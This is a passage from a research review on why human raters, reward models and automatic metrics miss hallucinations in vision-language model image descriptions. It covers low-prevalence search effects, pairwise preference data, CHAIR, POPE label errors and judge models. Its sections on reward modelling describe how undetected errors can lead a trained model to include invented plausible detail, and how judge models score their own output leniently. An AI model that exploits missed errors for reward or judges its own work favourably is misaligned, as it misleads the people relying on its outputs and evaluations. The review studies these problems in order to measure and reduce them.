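Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, objected that many of these people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key, because pressing "absent" becomes automatic after a long run of displays without a target. To test this, they had 20 young adults look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit in 1,400 displays. Half of them could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

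The last column of the table below shows results for participants with that key, and all other results are for participants without it. Sensitivity (d') and threshold (c) are calculated from the group averages using the formulas in the first section.

| Displays with a tool | Missed | False alarms | d' | c | Missed, with a correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
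| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

Without the key, people could tell tools from other objects equally well however often tools appeared, but their threshold for saying "present" more than doubled as tools became rarer.

With the correction key, the rise in misses was no longer statistically significant. Participants used the key almost only to correct misses. Before their corrections, they had missed 27% of the rarest targets, about as many as the group without the key. People without the key slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them about it, which suggests that they sometimes knew.

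The objection explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it. Misses still rose from 4% to 10% with the correction key, and a group of ten people is too small to rule out a real increase. Wolfe and colleagues also penalised people for answering too fast, but misses remained frequent. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people may have spent the extra time waiting instead of searching. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe had people search simulated X-rays of luggage, a harder task, and found that they often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers.

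Hasty key presses are also unlikely to explain errors in mammography, where doctors take much longer over each case. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later saw the same 100 cases in one session, where half were positive. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in that session. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 study of radiologists in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy.

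*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched for the same kind of target at medium prevalence (around 50%) and at low prevalence. At low prevalence, the threshold for reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which is often a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

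Rarity affects the earlier steps too. A widely used model has two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target and one for how long they search before giving up. Eye-tracking studies support both thresholds. People often never look at a rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than a common one. A rater who expects no errors may therefore stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before calling something an error.

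Hasty key presses are probably the least important cause of missed errors in annotation, because raters take seconds or minutes over each item and can often go back, as SHEEP's raters could. The EEG study also supports this, although it did not test low prevalence, since half of its sentences were wrong. Brain responses to missed errors looked much like responses to correct words. If people had noticed the errors but pressed the wrong key, their brain responses should have looked like those to the errors they caught.

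### Better models make errors rarer

Saito and colleagues' published statistics for each model show how quickly errors are becoming rare. The last three columns are calculated from their figures, and the column for whole descriptions assumes that errors occur independently.

| Model | Wrong sentences | Sentences per image | Descriptions with an error | Sentences read per wrong one | Words read per wrong sentence |
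|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 8.8 | 93% | 3.8 | 69 |
| Llama 4 | 14.8% | 7.4 | 69% | 6.8 | 129 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 6.4 | 42% | 12 | 179 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.6% | 5.0 | 33% | 13 | 229 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 4.5 | 26% | 15 | 238 |

A GPT-5 description of 4.5 sentences has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.935^4.5). A rater reads about 15 sentences, or more than three descriptions, for each wrong sentence. Nearly every ShareGPT description contains a wrong sentence. Some of the difference is due to length. If GPT-5 wrote 8.8 sentences per image with the same error rate, about 45% of its descriptions would contain an error.

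Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much this could matter. A rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, should set the threshold at

c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d'

where p is the share of sentences that are wrong. Take the rater from the first section, whose sensitivity is 2.1. If half of the sentences are wrong, the best threshold is 0 and the rater catches 85% of the errors. At ShareGPT's error rate the best threshold is 0.48, and detection falls to 71%. At GPT-5's rate it is 1.27, and detection falls to 41%.

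The rater's eyesight and effort are the same in all three cases. At GPT-5's rate, accuracy is about 95% with the cautious threshold and 85% with the neutral one. Rewarding accuracy therefore encourages raters to miss more than half of the errors.

People adjust less than this. In the tool search, their threshold moved about two thirds to three quarters as far as the formula prescribes. If raters moved theirs 70% as far, they would catch about 76% of the errors at ShareGPT's error rate and 56% at GPT-5's. These figures assume that raters are equally sensitive to both models' errors. The GPT-5 figure is therefore probably too high, because stronger models make subtler errors.

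Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed set low prevalence at 2% to 5%, and few set it above 10%, where some VLM error rates fall. The shift in threshold grew roughly in proportion to the drop in prevalence, so the predicted effect is probably milder at error rates of 15% or 25%.

The threshold also shifted more when people learned after every answer whether they were right, because each confirmation reminded them how rare targets were. Raters seldom get such feedback. In searches, removing it usually makes the shift smaller or eliminates it, though Fleck and Mitroff found a clear shift without feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rare. A rater who hardly ever sees a clear colour error might then start to flag a cream mug described as white. This is most plausible for claims with vague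 boundaries.

Expectations can come from instructions as well as experience. In *Great expectations*, two groups received slightly different initial instructions and no feedback, and the difference in instructions had a major effect on how they searched. A rater who hears that a model is excellent may therefore become cautious about reporting errors before seeing any descriptions.

Some kinds of error can also be rare even when errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise. If the same thing happens in annotation, raters who are used to wrong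 colours and objects could overlook an unusual error, such as a shadow described as falling the wrong way.

### Length, time, fatigue and pay

Long descriptions combine several of these problems. Raters have more claims to choose from, more comparisons to make and more chances to miss a second error. Published annotation data don't isolate the effect of length, and the drop in marked errors towards the end of HalDec-Bench's descriptions has more than one possible cause. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to show raters the same sentences in different positions.

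Time limits clearly reduce accuracy when a rater needs longer than the limit, for example to count a crowd. It is less clear whether they also make people more reluctant to report what they see. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference in the threshold shift between searches limited to under 6 seconds, searches limited to 8 to 12 seconds and searches with no limit. They note that experiments with short limits often used simpler displays, which could hide an effect.

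More time doesn't help if the rater isn't thinking about the task. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested people in conditions much like crowd work. They paid participants on the online platform Prolific £12 to search 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

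People missed rare targets more often than common ones, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of that difference. When their minds wandered, they were less accurate but took longer to decide that a target was absent. If a project uses working time to identify careless raters, a distracted rater could therefore look careful. The researchers observed mind wandering but did not cause it, so boredom or tiredness might have produced both the wandering and the misses.

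Screening participants by approval rating also has limits. All 71 participants had a rating of at least 95% from earlier studies, but the team had to exclude 11 of them. Seven had spent more than a minute on a single display, and four had answered more than five displays in under a quarter of a second each, too fast for a real search.

Annotation projects can involve far more judgements. In HalDec-Bench, each trusted annotator judged roughly 6,700 to 13,400 sentences, based on the average of 6.7 sentences per image. A single batch between quality checks had about 1,300 sentences, close to the number of judgements in the entire mind-wandering experiment. Annotators could spread the work over many sessions, so the comparison is more relevant to monotony than to tiredness on a given day. Saito and colleagues don't report whether detection got worse over the course of a batch.

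Paying people for correct answers did little to reduce the Moses illusion. In two experiments with 613 students, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some participants 30 cents for each right answer and took away 30 cents for each wrong one. Skipping a question cost nothing. Students with this incentive missed the error in 7.8 of the 20 questions that contained one, on average, compared with 8.9 for students without it.

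Most of that small gain came from students skipping more questions. With the incentive, students correctly rejected 46% of the wrong questions, compared with 44% without it, a difference that was not significant. Both groups wrongly rejected 11% of the good questions. The money made students more cautious about answering but hardly better at noticing mistakes. This suggests that lack of effort is not the main reason people miss errors, at least when they don't know which word to doubt.

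Rewards can change what people look for in a visual search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people were better at finding rare targets when different targets carried different rewards than when all rewards were equal. But prevalence had more influence than reward when the two favoured different targets.

Pay per item rewards speed. Suppose a project pays 50 cents per description. A rater who spends three minutes on each earns $10 an hour, and one who skims each in a minute earns $30. Whether skimming has consequences for the rater depends on how the project checks the work. Liu and colleagues allowed their annotators 11 seconds per statement. At that pace, a careful rater spends almost three minutes reading GPT-5's descriptions per wrong sentence, compared with about 40 seconds for ShareGPT's. A rater who approved all of GPT-5's sentences without reading them would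 be right 93.5% of the time, well above the 85% accuracy that Gunjal and colleagues required of their raters in training.

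## What happens when raters compare two descriptions

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two descriptions of the same image and chooses the better one. The rater can stop checking as soon as one description seems better, whereas marking errors requires going through the whole text, because any unmarked sentence counts as correct. The choice also doesn't show which claims the rater checked. Raters weigh accuracy against detail and style, so they may notice an error and still choose the description that contains it.

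Comparing two descriptions can make some errors easier to find. Suppose two VLMs describe the kitchen from the first section, and one calls the mug white while the other calls it blue. At least one is wrong, so the rater has a reason to look at the mug. An invented spoon is harder to catch, because the other description usually won't mention a spoon. The rater can easily assume that the spoon is in the image and the other model left it out, and count it in favour of the description that includes it.

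If both descriptions mention the nonexistent spoon, even a rater who notices the error can't use it to choose between them, so the choice carries no information about the error. When the same model writes both descriptions, this problem is worst for the errors it makes most often. If a model mentions the spoon in 80% of its descriptions of the kitchen and writes two independently, both mention it in 64% of pairs and neither does in 4%. Only the remaining 32% of pairs can give a reward model any information about the spoon. If the model mentions the spoon 95% of the time, that share falls below 10%.

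### Asking which answer hallucinates less

Early work tried to separate accuracy from helpfulness. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 comparisons to train LLaVA-RLHF, a VLM. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with a reward model.

Crowd workers first answered which of two responses had fewer hallucinations. Only if they called it a tie did they say which was more helpful or less incorrect. Extra detail therefore can't make up for an error that the rater has noticed. But a rater who overlooks the error will call a tie and then judge helpfulness, and may well prefer the description with an invented object. The comparisons cost about $3,000 in total, or 30 cents each, which pays for one minute of work at $18 an hour.

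One published example shows how hard it can be to separate helpful detail from unsupported detail. The reference answer to a question about where a photograph was taken is an airport in Houston, inferred from a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" slogan. LLaVA-RLHF named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport, and Sun and colleagues present this as a more helpful answer. But Houston has two large airports, and the slogan doesn't identify which one.

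*LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) used a similar question to evaluate a training method rather than to collect training data. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two answers for each of 80 images with questions. Both answers came from the small VLM Idefics2-8B, one from a version trained with the new method and the other from a version trained with an older one. The heading asked workers to choose the response "with Less Hallucination", and they had to give a reason, which the team reviewed. Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 depending on the older method and the source of the images. Workers preferred the new method's answers throughout.

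The rule for ties loses information. Workers had to choose "tie" if both answers were factually incorrect, so an answer with one error would tie with an answer with four. But the instructions also said that the chosen answer only had to be better than the other, not perfect, so a worker comparing two incorrect answers could reasonably follow either instruction.

It is also unclear how much hallucinations influenced the workers' preference. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues report automatic measures for the same benchmarks, which found that only about 5% to 8% of each version's answers mentioned an absent object. That would be four to six of the 80 answers. Unless most verdicts were ties, workers must often have based their choice on something other than absent objects, such as a wrong colour or count, or the general quality of the answer.

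### The case against overall rankings

*RLHF-V*, in which annotators corrected answers instead of ranking them, argues that a single verdict on a long answer is often ambiguous. If one description misreads the clock and the other invents a chair, raters have to decide which mistake is worse, and they will not all agree. Even a clear preference doesn't reveal the right answer, because the preferred description may also give the wrong time.

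"RLHF-V: Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback" divides the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts: what people actually value, such as accuracy; shallow bias, or features that happen to correlate with preferred answers in the data, such as certain words; and random variation in wording. A reward model is trained only on the final choice, which doesn't show which part explains it. A correction changes only the wrong words, so it removes most of the shallow bias and random variation.

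To test this, the team trained the same VLM, Muffin, on either their corrections or 2,200 hallucination comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. With only 200 corrected answers, Muffin hallucinated about as often as with all 2,200 comparisons. This is good evidence that corrections were more efficient in this case, but people corrected Muffin's own answers, while the comparisons involved another model's. Training on a model's own mistakes may help regardless of how people label them.

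### Agreement on major errors

Clearer instructions can make these comparisons less ambiguous. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test set for reward models, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired expert annotators at $250 an hour. On image descriptions and other open-ended tasks, three annotators judged whether each response in a pair was correct and then chose the better one.

In pilot rounds, some annotators flagged points that the picture left unclear, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team then told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, and listed what counted as major. The share of responses on which all three annotators gave the same correctness verdict rose from 61% to 75%. Agreement between any two annotators therefore rose from 74% to 83%, and the free-marginal coefficient would rise from 0.48 to 0.67.

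Some of this gain is real, since nobody can settle the question of the liquid from the picture. But agreement also rises if annotators stop reporting small errors that they can see. In an invented example, a description mentions four lemons when there are three, and each of three annotators flags the mistake half the time. All three then agree in 25% of cases. If the new instructions lead each of them to flag it only 10% of the time, all three agree in 73% of cases, nearly always that the description is correct. Yasunaga and colleagues don't report how the change affected how often annotators flagged small errors.

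The correctness verdict also depends on more than hallucinations. A true caption such as "this is a photo of a person" can fail for being too generic, and a description may pass despite containing several small false statements.

In 389 of the 791 pairs of long captions in the finished test set (49%), the majority judged both captions correct or both incorrect, so the label depends on which one annotators preferred overall. The instructions for that judgment listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, among other things. In one such pair, about a bunch of carrots, annotators preferred the longer caption, which described the colours, the rootlets and the soft focus in more detail. A caption like that could have won even if it contained a small error.

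### What decided the votes in CapArena

*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies devoted to detailed descriptions. The researchers collected 6,522 votes on pairs of captions written by 14 VLMs and by people. They had first tried scores from 1 to 5, but most captions covered the main content of the image, and annotators could not agree on exact grades.

More than ten graduate students in language processing voted on which of two captions was better, after a trial round and joint meetings. The guidelines covered precision (whether the details are right) and informativeness (whether the caption includes the important things). Annotators had to penalise captions heavily for mentioning objects that were clearly absent. They were told to ignore length and style, but also to mark down needlessly long captions. They could call a tie if they could not decide.

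In most of the published examples with a winner, a factual point decided the vote. In one picture, a dog sat on someone's lap and hid the person's upper body. GPT-4o described a person with the head of a dog, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the scene correctly and won. In another pair, one caption mentioned a dent in a car and the other said there was no apparent damage. In both cases the captions contradict each other, so the annotator knows what to check. Informativeness decided one vote. The losing caption accurately called the figure in a mural a woman, but the winning caption identified a spiritual figure. The team chose these examples to explain the guidelines, so they don't show how often each reason decided a vote.

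In one case from a separate list of model failures, a caption described a grey cat raising its paw, but the paw belonged to a second cat that was mostly out of view. If another model made the same plausible assumption, an annotator comparing the two captions could easily miss the error, because the captions would agree and the annotator would have no special reason to look at the paw.

Annotators took 142 seconds per vote on average, which is much longer than the minute that 30 cents pays for but still little time for a complete check. In a related test by the same team, GPT-4o's captions average about 116 words. Reading two captions of that length takes about a minute at 240 words a minute, which leaves around 80 seconds for looking at the image. If the two captions together contain 50 checkable claims, an annotator has 1.6 seconds for each.

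Annotators agreed 78.2% of the time in a check on 400 pairs, and 68.3% of the time in a second check that treated a tie as a third answer. Cheng and colleagues also sorted pairs by how far apart the two models were in the final ranking. They compared agreement between annotators with a rule that always picks the longer caption.

| Distance between the two models in the ranking | Annotators agree with each other | Longer-caption rule agrees with the votes |
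|---|---|---|
| Largest | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Second largest | 65.0% | 59.3% |
| Second smallest | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| Smallest | 62.0% | 52.1% |
| All pairs | 68.3% | 58.5% |

Annotators agree less as the models get closer in quality, which is also when small errors are most likely to matter. The team attributes the disagreement to different views of what is important in an image, not to mistakes by annotators. The two causes are hard to distinguish using only the votes. If only one annotator notices a misplaced object, the two may vote differently, and each can give a sensible reason.

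The longer-caption rule does fairly well even though it ignores the image and what the captions say. This is partly because the weakest models also write short captions, so the longer caption is often the better one. The rule does worse on closely matched models, where this explanation applies less.

GPT-4o ranked first, slightly above the human writers, so annotators liked its captions at least as much as the human ones. GPT-4o didn't necessarily make fewer errors, because a caption can also rank higher by covering more of the scene. The team notes that the human writers sometimes left out details that GPT-4o included.

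### How much length and detail count

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had no such guidelines. It analysed 30,000 votes by users of a public website, who put their own questions to two anonymous VLMs and picked the better response. It estimated how features such as length and formatting affected the votes, after allowing for each model's overall strength.

Length had a larger effect than any other style feature, and its effect was largest when users only wanted a description of the image. Its log-odds coefficient was 0.46 for these requests and 0.27 overall. If two responses are otherwise evenly matched, one that is longer by one unit on the team's scale of length difference has a 61% chance of winning for description requests and a 57% chance across all requests. The number of entities mentioned had a smaller effect for description requests, with a coefficient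 of 0.09.

Raters may prefer a longer description because it contains more useful and accurate information, not because of its length. The two arena studies, for example, explain the success of the InternVL2 model family differently. Chou and colleagues attribute its high position mainly to style, while Cheng's team credits its large vision component. Cheng's annotators were told to ignore length, which makes style a less likely explanation for their votes, but InternVL2's captions in the related test were about twice as long as GPT-4o's.

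In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) tested the effects of length and content separately. They started with short human captions, such as one about three girls playing a video game together, and had GPT-4o-mini write two longer versions matched for length. One added details from other people's captions of the same image, such as the kind of console, and the other padded the original with phrases like "in the current situation". Thirty participants compared descriptions in pairs and preferred the detailed version to the padded one.

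People therefore seem to value information more than length, at least in short descriptions. That is encouraging for the quality of descriptions but less so for catching errors, because a hallucinated detail also looks informative. "Using a Nintendo Wii with wheels" sounds equally specific whether or not the girls are holding one, so a rater has to check the image to know. Kapur and colleagues did not test whether participants also preferred specific descriptions that were wrong.

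Raters showed a similar preference when choosing between news captions. In *Understanding Human Heuristics in Context-Sensitive Image Captioning*, a study by Jiang, Dale and Lu, 192 students imagined they were journalists and chose between a journalist's caption and one by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. Students who saw only the photograph chose the AI caption 53% of the time, about chance. When both the students and the model had the news article, students chose the AI caption 61% of the time.

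In a workshop version of the study, Jiang, Lu and Dale (2025) found that an increase of one standard deviation in caption length was associated with about 54% higher odds of being chosen, although the model was instructed to write about 25 words. A closer match between caption and image, as measured by an automatic score, was associated with about 27% higher odds. Students without the article could not check many of the names and events in the captions, so their choices are weak evidence of how well they detect hallucinations. The caption features also varied together, so students may have preferred something else that longer captions tended to have.

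### How missed errors change the reward

A simple model shows how detection and a taste for detail combine. Suppose description A is correct, while description B is richer but contains one error. Let d be the chance that a rater notices the error, a the chance that they choose A if they notice it, and q the chance that they choose B if they don't. The chance that a rater chooses A is then

P(A) = d × a + (1 − d) × (1 − q)

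For illustration, let a be 0.9 and q be 0.65. If raters notice 60% of errors, they choose A in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 68% of cases. If they notice 30%, they choose it in about 52%. Nobody has measured a or q for VLM descriptions. Yasunaga's annotators recorded both correctness and preference, which could give an estimate of a, but the team does not report how often annotators preferred a response they had judged incorrect.

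Reward models usually learn from such choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Sun's team trained their reward model this way. Training penalises the model when it gives a low probability to the choice a rater made. With many similar pairs, the penalty is smallest when the predicted probability equals P, the share of raters who chose A. The reward gap is then ln(P/(1 − P)).

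| Errors noticed (d) | Raters who choose A | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 90% | 84.5% | 1.70 |
| 60% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 51.5% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 40.5% | −0.38 |

When raters detect 60% of errors, the reward model learns to score the correct description clearly higher. At 30%, it learns to score the two almost equally. Below about 27%, it learns to score the description with the error higher, even though nine in ten raters who notice the error reject it. This threshold rises if raters who miss the error choose the richer text more often. If they choose it 80% of the time instead of 65%, raters have to notice at least 43% of errors to keep the reward model from scoring the wrong description higher.

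Collecting more comparisons solves only part of the problem. About 30 comparisons are enough to tell a 68% preference from an even split, but a 51.5% preference takes more than 4,000. If detection is below the turning point, more data makes the reward model more likely to favor the description with the error, because raters who miss the error don't choose at random. If they did, P(A) could never fall below 50%, and at 30% detection the gap would still be 0.49.

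The reward model can also learn a general trade-off between adding detail and risking an error. Suppose raters choose the richer description 65% of the time when it is entirely correct. The extra detail then adds 0.62 to the reward, and the penalty for an error can be calculated from the gaps in the table. The penalty is 2.82 if raters notice every error, 1.37 if they notice 60% of errors, and 0.68 if they notice 30%.

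Adding detail increases a VLM's reward on average as long as the risk of an error is less than 0.62 divided by the penalty. If raters detect every error, this limit is 22%. If they detect 60% of errors, it is 45%. If they detect only 30%, it is 91%, and the VLM would do best by including nearly anything plausible.

Small gaps can have large effects because training amplifies them. Sun's team used a standard method that maximises the reward while penalising the VLM for moving away from its original behaviour. If training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With a β of 0.1, a gap of 0.06 multiplies the odds of the correct description by 1.8, while a gap of −0.38 multiplies the odds of the description with the error by about 47.

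These calculations assume that the reward model detects errors in new descriptions, but in early experiments, Sun's team found that theirs sometimes missed hallucinations in the answers of the VLM they were training. An undetected error carries no penalty, and the added detail still raises the VLM's reward. The team also observed that models trained with RLHF often write longer answers, which tend to contain more hallucinations.

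They responded by reducing the reward for longer descriptions and by giving the reward model extra facts about each image, such as five human-written captions. The captions help it detect an invented object if raters caught one in a similar case. But they don't correct the raters' choices, so if raters preferred a description because they missed its error, the reward model still learns from that preference.

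## People and automatic hallucination checks compared

Automatic checks cost less than human raters. A program can compare the objects in a description with a list of what the image contains, ask the VLM yes-or-no questions about objects, or have a second model judge the text. The lists and questions rely on labels that people made earlier. Researchers usually use people's labels to test judge models too, which makes it hard to show that a model detects hallucinations better than people do.

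### Comparing a description with a list of objects

CHAIR, the metric by Rohrbach and colleagues, works by matching words. The program splits a sentence into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map the words to COCO's 80 kinds of object, so "player" counts as a person. It treats some pairs of words as a unit, so that a hot dog doesn't count as a dog. It then checks each object against the human labels and captions and calculates two scores:

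CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences that mention an absent object / all sentences

The caption about a woman talking on a phone "while sitting on a bench" mentions a person, a phone and a bench. One of these three objects, the bench, is not in the image, so CHAIRi is 0.33. CHAIRs is 1 because the caption's only sentence contains an invented object.

In the kitchen description from the first section, CHAIR could catch only one of the four errors, the invented spoon. It ignores the colour of the mug, the position of the cat and the number of lemons. COCO has no category for lemons, so CHAIR would miss even an invented one.

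Researchers still use CHAIR for much longer texts than the short captions it was designed for. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions and counts whole descriptions instead of sentences. One invented object makes the whole description count as an error, so a model that writes longer descriptions will score worse even if it makes no more errors per object.

Petryk and colleagues designed ALOHa to cover objects outside COCO's list. It works in four steps:

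1. A language model lists the objects in the description and in human captions of the same image, including their attributes, as in "purple shirt". An object detector adds what it finds in the image.
2. The program adds plain nouns to the reference list, so "shirt" is acceptable if people wrote "white shirt", but "purple shirt" is not an exact match. It also drops objects that the description mentions only as a possibility.
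3. A second language model turns each phrase into numbers that represent its meaning. The program pairs the description's objects with the reference objects so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
4. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner. The lowest score becomes the score of the whole description.

In captions with a hallucination, ALOHa correctly identified a hallucinated object 20.3% of the time on HAT, compared with 6.7% for CHAIR. The researchers also created errors by swapping objects in captions from nocaps, an image collection that includes objects outside COCO's categories. On those captions, ALOHa's rate was 45.2% and CHAIR's was 14.4%. The paper describes these gaps as 13.6% and 30.8% more hallucinated objects, but they are differences in percentage points.

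CHAIR did better than ALOHa on FOIL-COCO (79.0% to 40.0%) because every swapped noun in that dataset comes from COCO's object list. A majority of three people noticed and located about 92% of the swaps, so people did better than both metrics even on the errors that suit CHAIR best.

ALOHa's 20.3% also means that in four out of five HAT captions, the object it rated most suspicious was not a hallucination. Some of those captions contain only a wrong verb or relation, which a comparison of objects can't find. ALOHa can also miss a hallucinated object that resembles a real one. In one example, it gave an invented "electric guitar" a high score because the human captions mentioned an acoustic guitar.

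### Asking about one object at a time

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, which asks the model questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of having it describe the image. POPE was designed to be a more stable measure, because description-based scores changed with the wording of the instruction and favoured short captions.

The most common version of POPE uses 500 COCO images with at least three labelled objects each. Each image has six questions, three about labelled objects, where the right answer is "yes", and three about unlabelled ones, where it is "no". The unlabelled objects are chosen at random, by how common they are in the dataset, or by how often they appear with the objects in the image. The last method is the hardest for models because its questions are about objects that would fit the scene. Each method produces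 3,000 questions.

POPE measures how a VLM answers questions, not whether a description is accurate. A model could correctly answer that there is no spoon in a kitchen and still mention one when describing it. *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes. It takes its labels from six existing datasets, so its reference answers are also only as accurate as earlier human labels.

### Mistakes in the human labels

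In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked POPE's labels by having two people relabel all 500 images and agree on each answer.

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

For most of the wrong "yes" labels, the original annotators had accepted a lookalike or related object, such as a scooter for a motorcycle, parsley for broccoli, or a mouse and keyboard for a laptop. The wrong "no" labels came from overlooked objects, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a bear and whether an airport vehicle counts as a car.

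The 1.7% figure understates how common overlooked objects are, because most of COCO's 80 kinds of object are absent from any one image. In the version with randomly chosen objects, about 5 of the 1,500 "no" labels were wrong. Each image has roughly 75 unlabeled kinds of object, so this suggests about one overlooked kind for every four images. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five cases.

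When Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions, the ranking of 17 models by F1 changed a lot. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions and the larger one to 44%, so the smaller one had gained more from incorrect "yes" labels. The changes in rank look larger than the changes in score because the top twelve models were originally within 1.4 points of each other.

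Wrong labels can penalise a model for correct answers. By the original labels, the larger model missed 254 of 1,500 objects. Correcting the labels reduced this to 78, so most of the objects it had supposedly missed were absent or debatable.

Lin, Niu and colleagues made an earlier correction in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) and found similar mistakes, including a plate labelled as a bowl and a monitor labelled as a TV. They also removed cases that were hard even for people, such as deciding whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table.

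#### Missing objects in detection datasets

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled 5,000 COCO images and three other datasets for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026). Annotators first marked every possible object of each kind, and others added missing ones in repeated rounds. At least 11 people then judged what each object was. Three experts checked a sample of 600 COCO images and found that 13.1% of the visible objects had no label in the original data. After the relabelling, 6.1% were still missing.

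The new COCO labels contain 40% more objects than the old ones, although reducing the share of missing objects from 13.1% to 6.1% should add only about 8%. Much of the difference probably arises because the team also labelled individual objects in groups and regions that the original dataset had ignored. Many of the added objects are small or uncertain. When the team counted only missing objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators had identified with high confidence, the number fell from 16,219 to 2,685.

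These rates count individual objects, while CHAIR and POPE use the labels only to determine whether a kind of object is present. If one of six chairs has no label, "chair" is still on the list. The omission matters when the unlabelled object is the only one of its kind, such as a single person far in the background. CHAIR then counts a correct mention of that person as a hallucination, unless one of the human captions also mentions a person. The lookalikes have the opposite effect. If a scooter is labelled as a motorcycle, a description that makes the same mistake passes.

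Researchers still trust such labels. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) builds yes-or-no questions from Pascal VOC and describes its category annotations as reliable. Penquitt's team also relabelled this dataset, and the experts found that 18.6% of the visible objects in it had no label.

Penquitt and colleagues also found that annotators who saw a suggested category were more likely to choose it than annotators who saw no suggestion. The effect appeared for Pascal VOC objects and COCO's kitchen objects, but hardly for street scenes. A description also suggests names for objects, so a rater who reads "bowl" and then looks at a deep plate may accept the word.

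### How judge models do on natural errors

A judge model can check any claim, including colours and positions. For HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues gave each model an image and one sentence at a time and asked it to rate how correct the sentence was from 0 to 100. They compared the scores with their human labels using AUROC, the percentage chance that a correct sentence scores higher than a wrong one. This is the same measure as the AUC in the EEG study, but on a scale of 0 to 100, so guessing gives 50.

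Gemini-3-Pro had the best average across eight describing models, 79.8, followed by GPT-5 with 77.9. Both averages hide large differences.

| Model that wrote the sentences | Sentences labelled wrong | AUROC of Gemini-3-Pro as judge | AUROC of GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| Llama 4 | 14.8% | 83.0 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 80.7 | 72.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.6% | 54.2 | 60.4 |
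| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 75.8 | 69.8 |

Stronger models' errors were harder to detect. No judge scored above 62.2 on Gemini-3-Pro's sentences, and Gemini-3-Pro itself did little better than chance.

Part of the reason is that models judge their own output more leniently. Gemini-3-Pro did better than GPT-5 on sentences from most other models, but six points worse on sentences it had written itself. GPT-4o also gave its own wrong sentences higher scores than Llama 4's wrong sentences. But self-preference can't be the main reason judges did poorly on Gemini-3-Pro's sentences, since judges from other companies did poorly on them too.

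The judges were also more likely to accept sentences from the beginning of a description, whether these were right or wrong. They saw each sentence separately and didn't know its position, so something about the sentences themselves must have caused this. Saito and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards the general overviews that usually open a description. The judges were worst at detecting errors in numbers and in direction, such as which way a person is facing.

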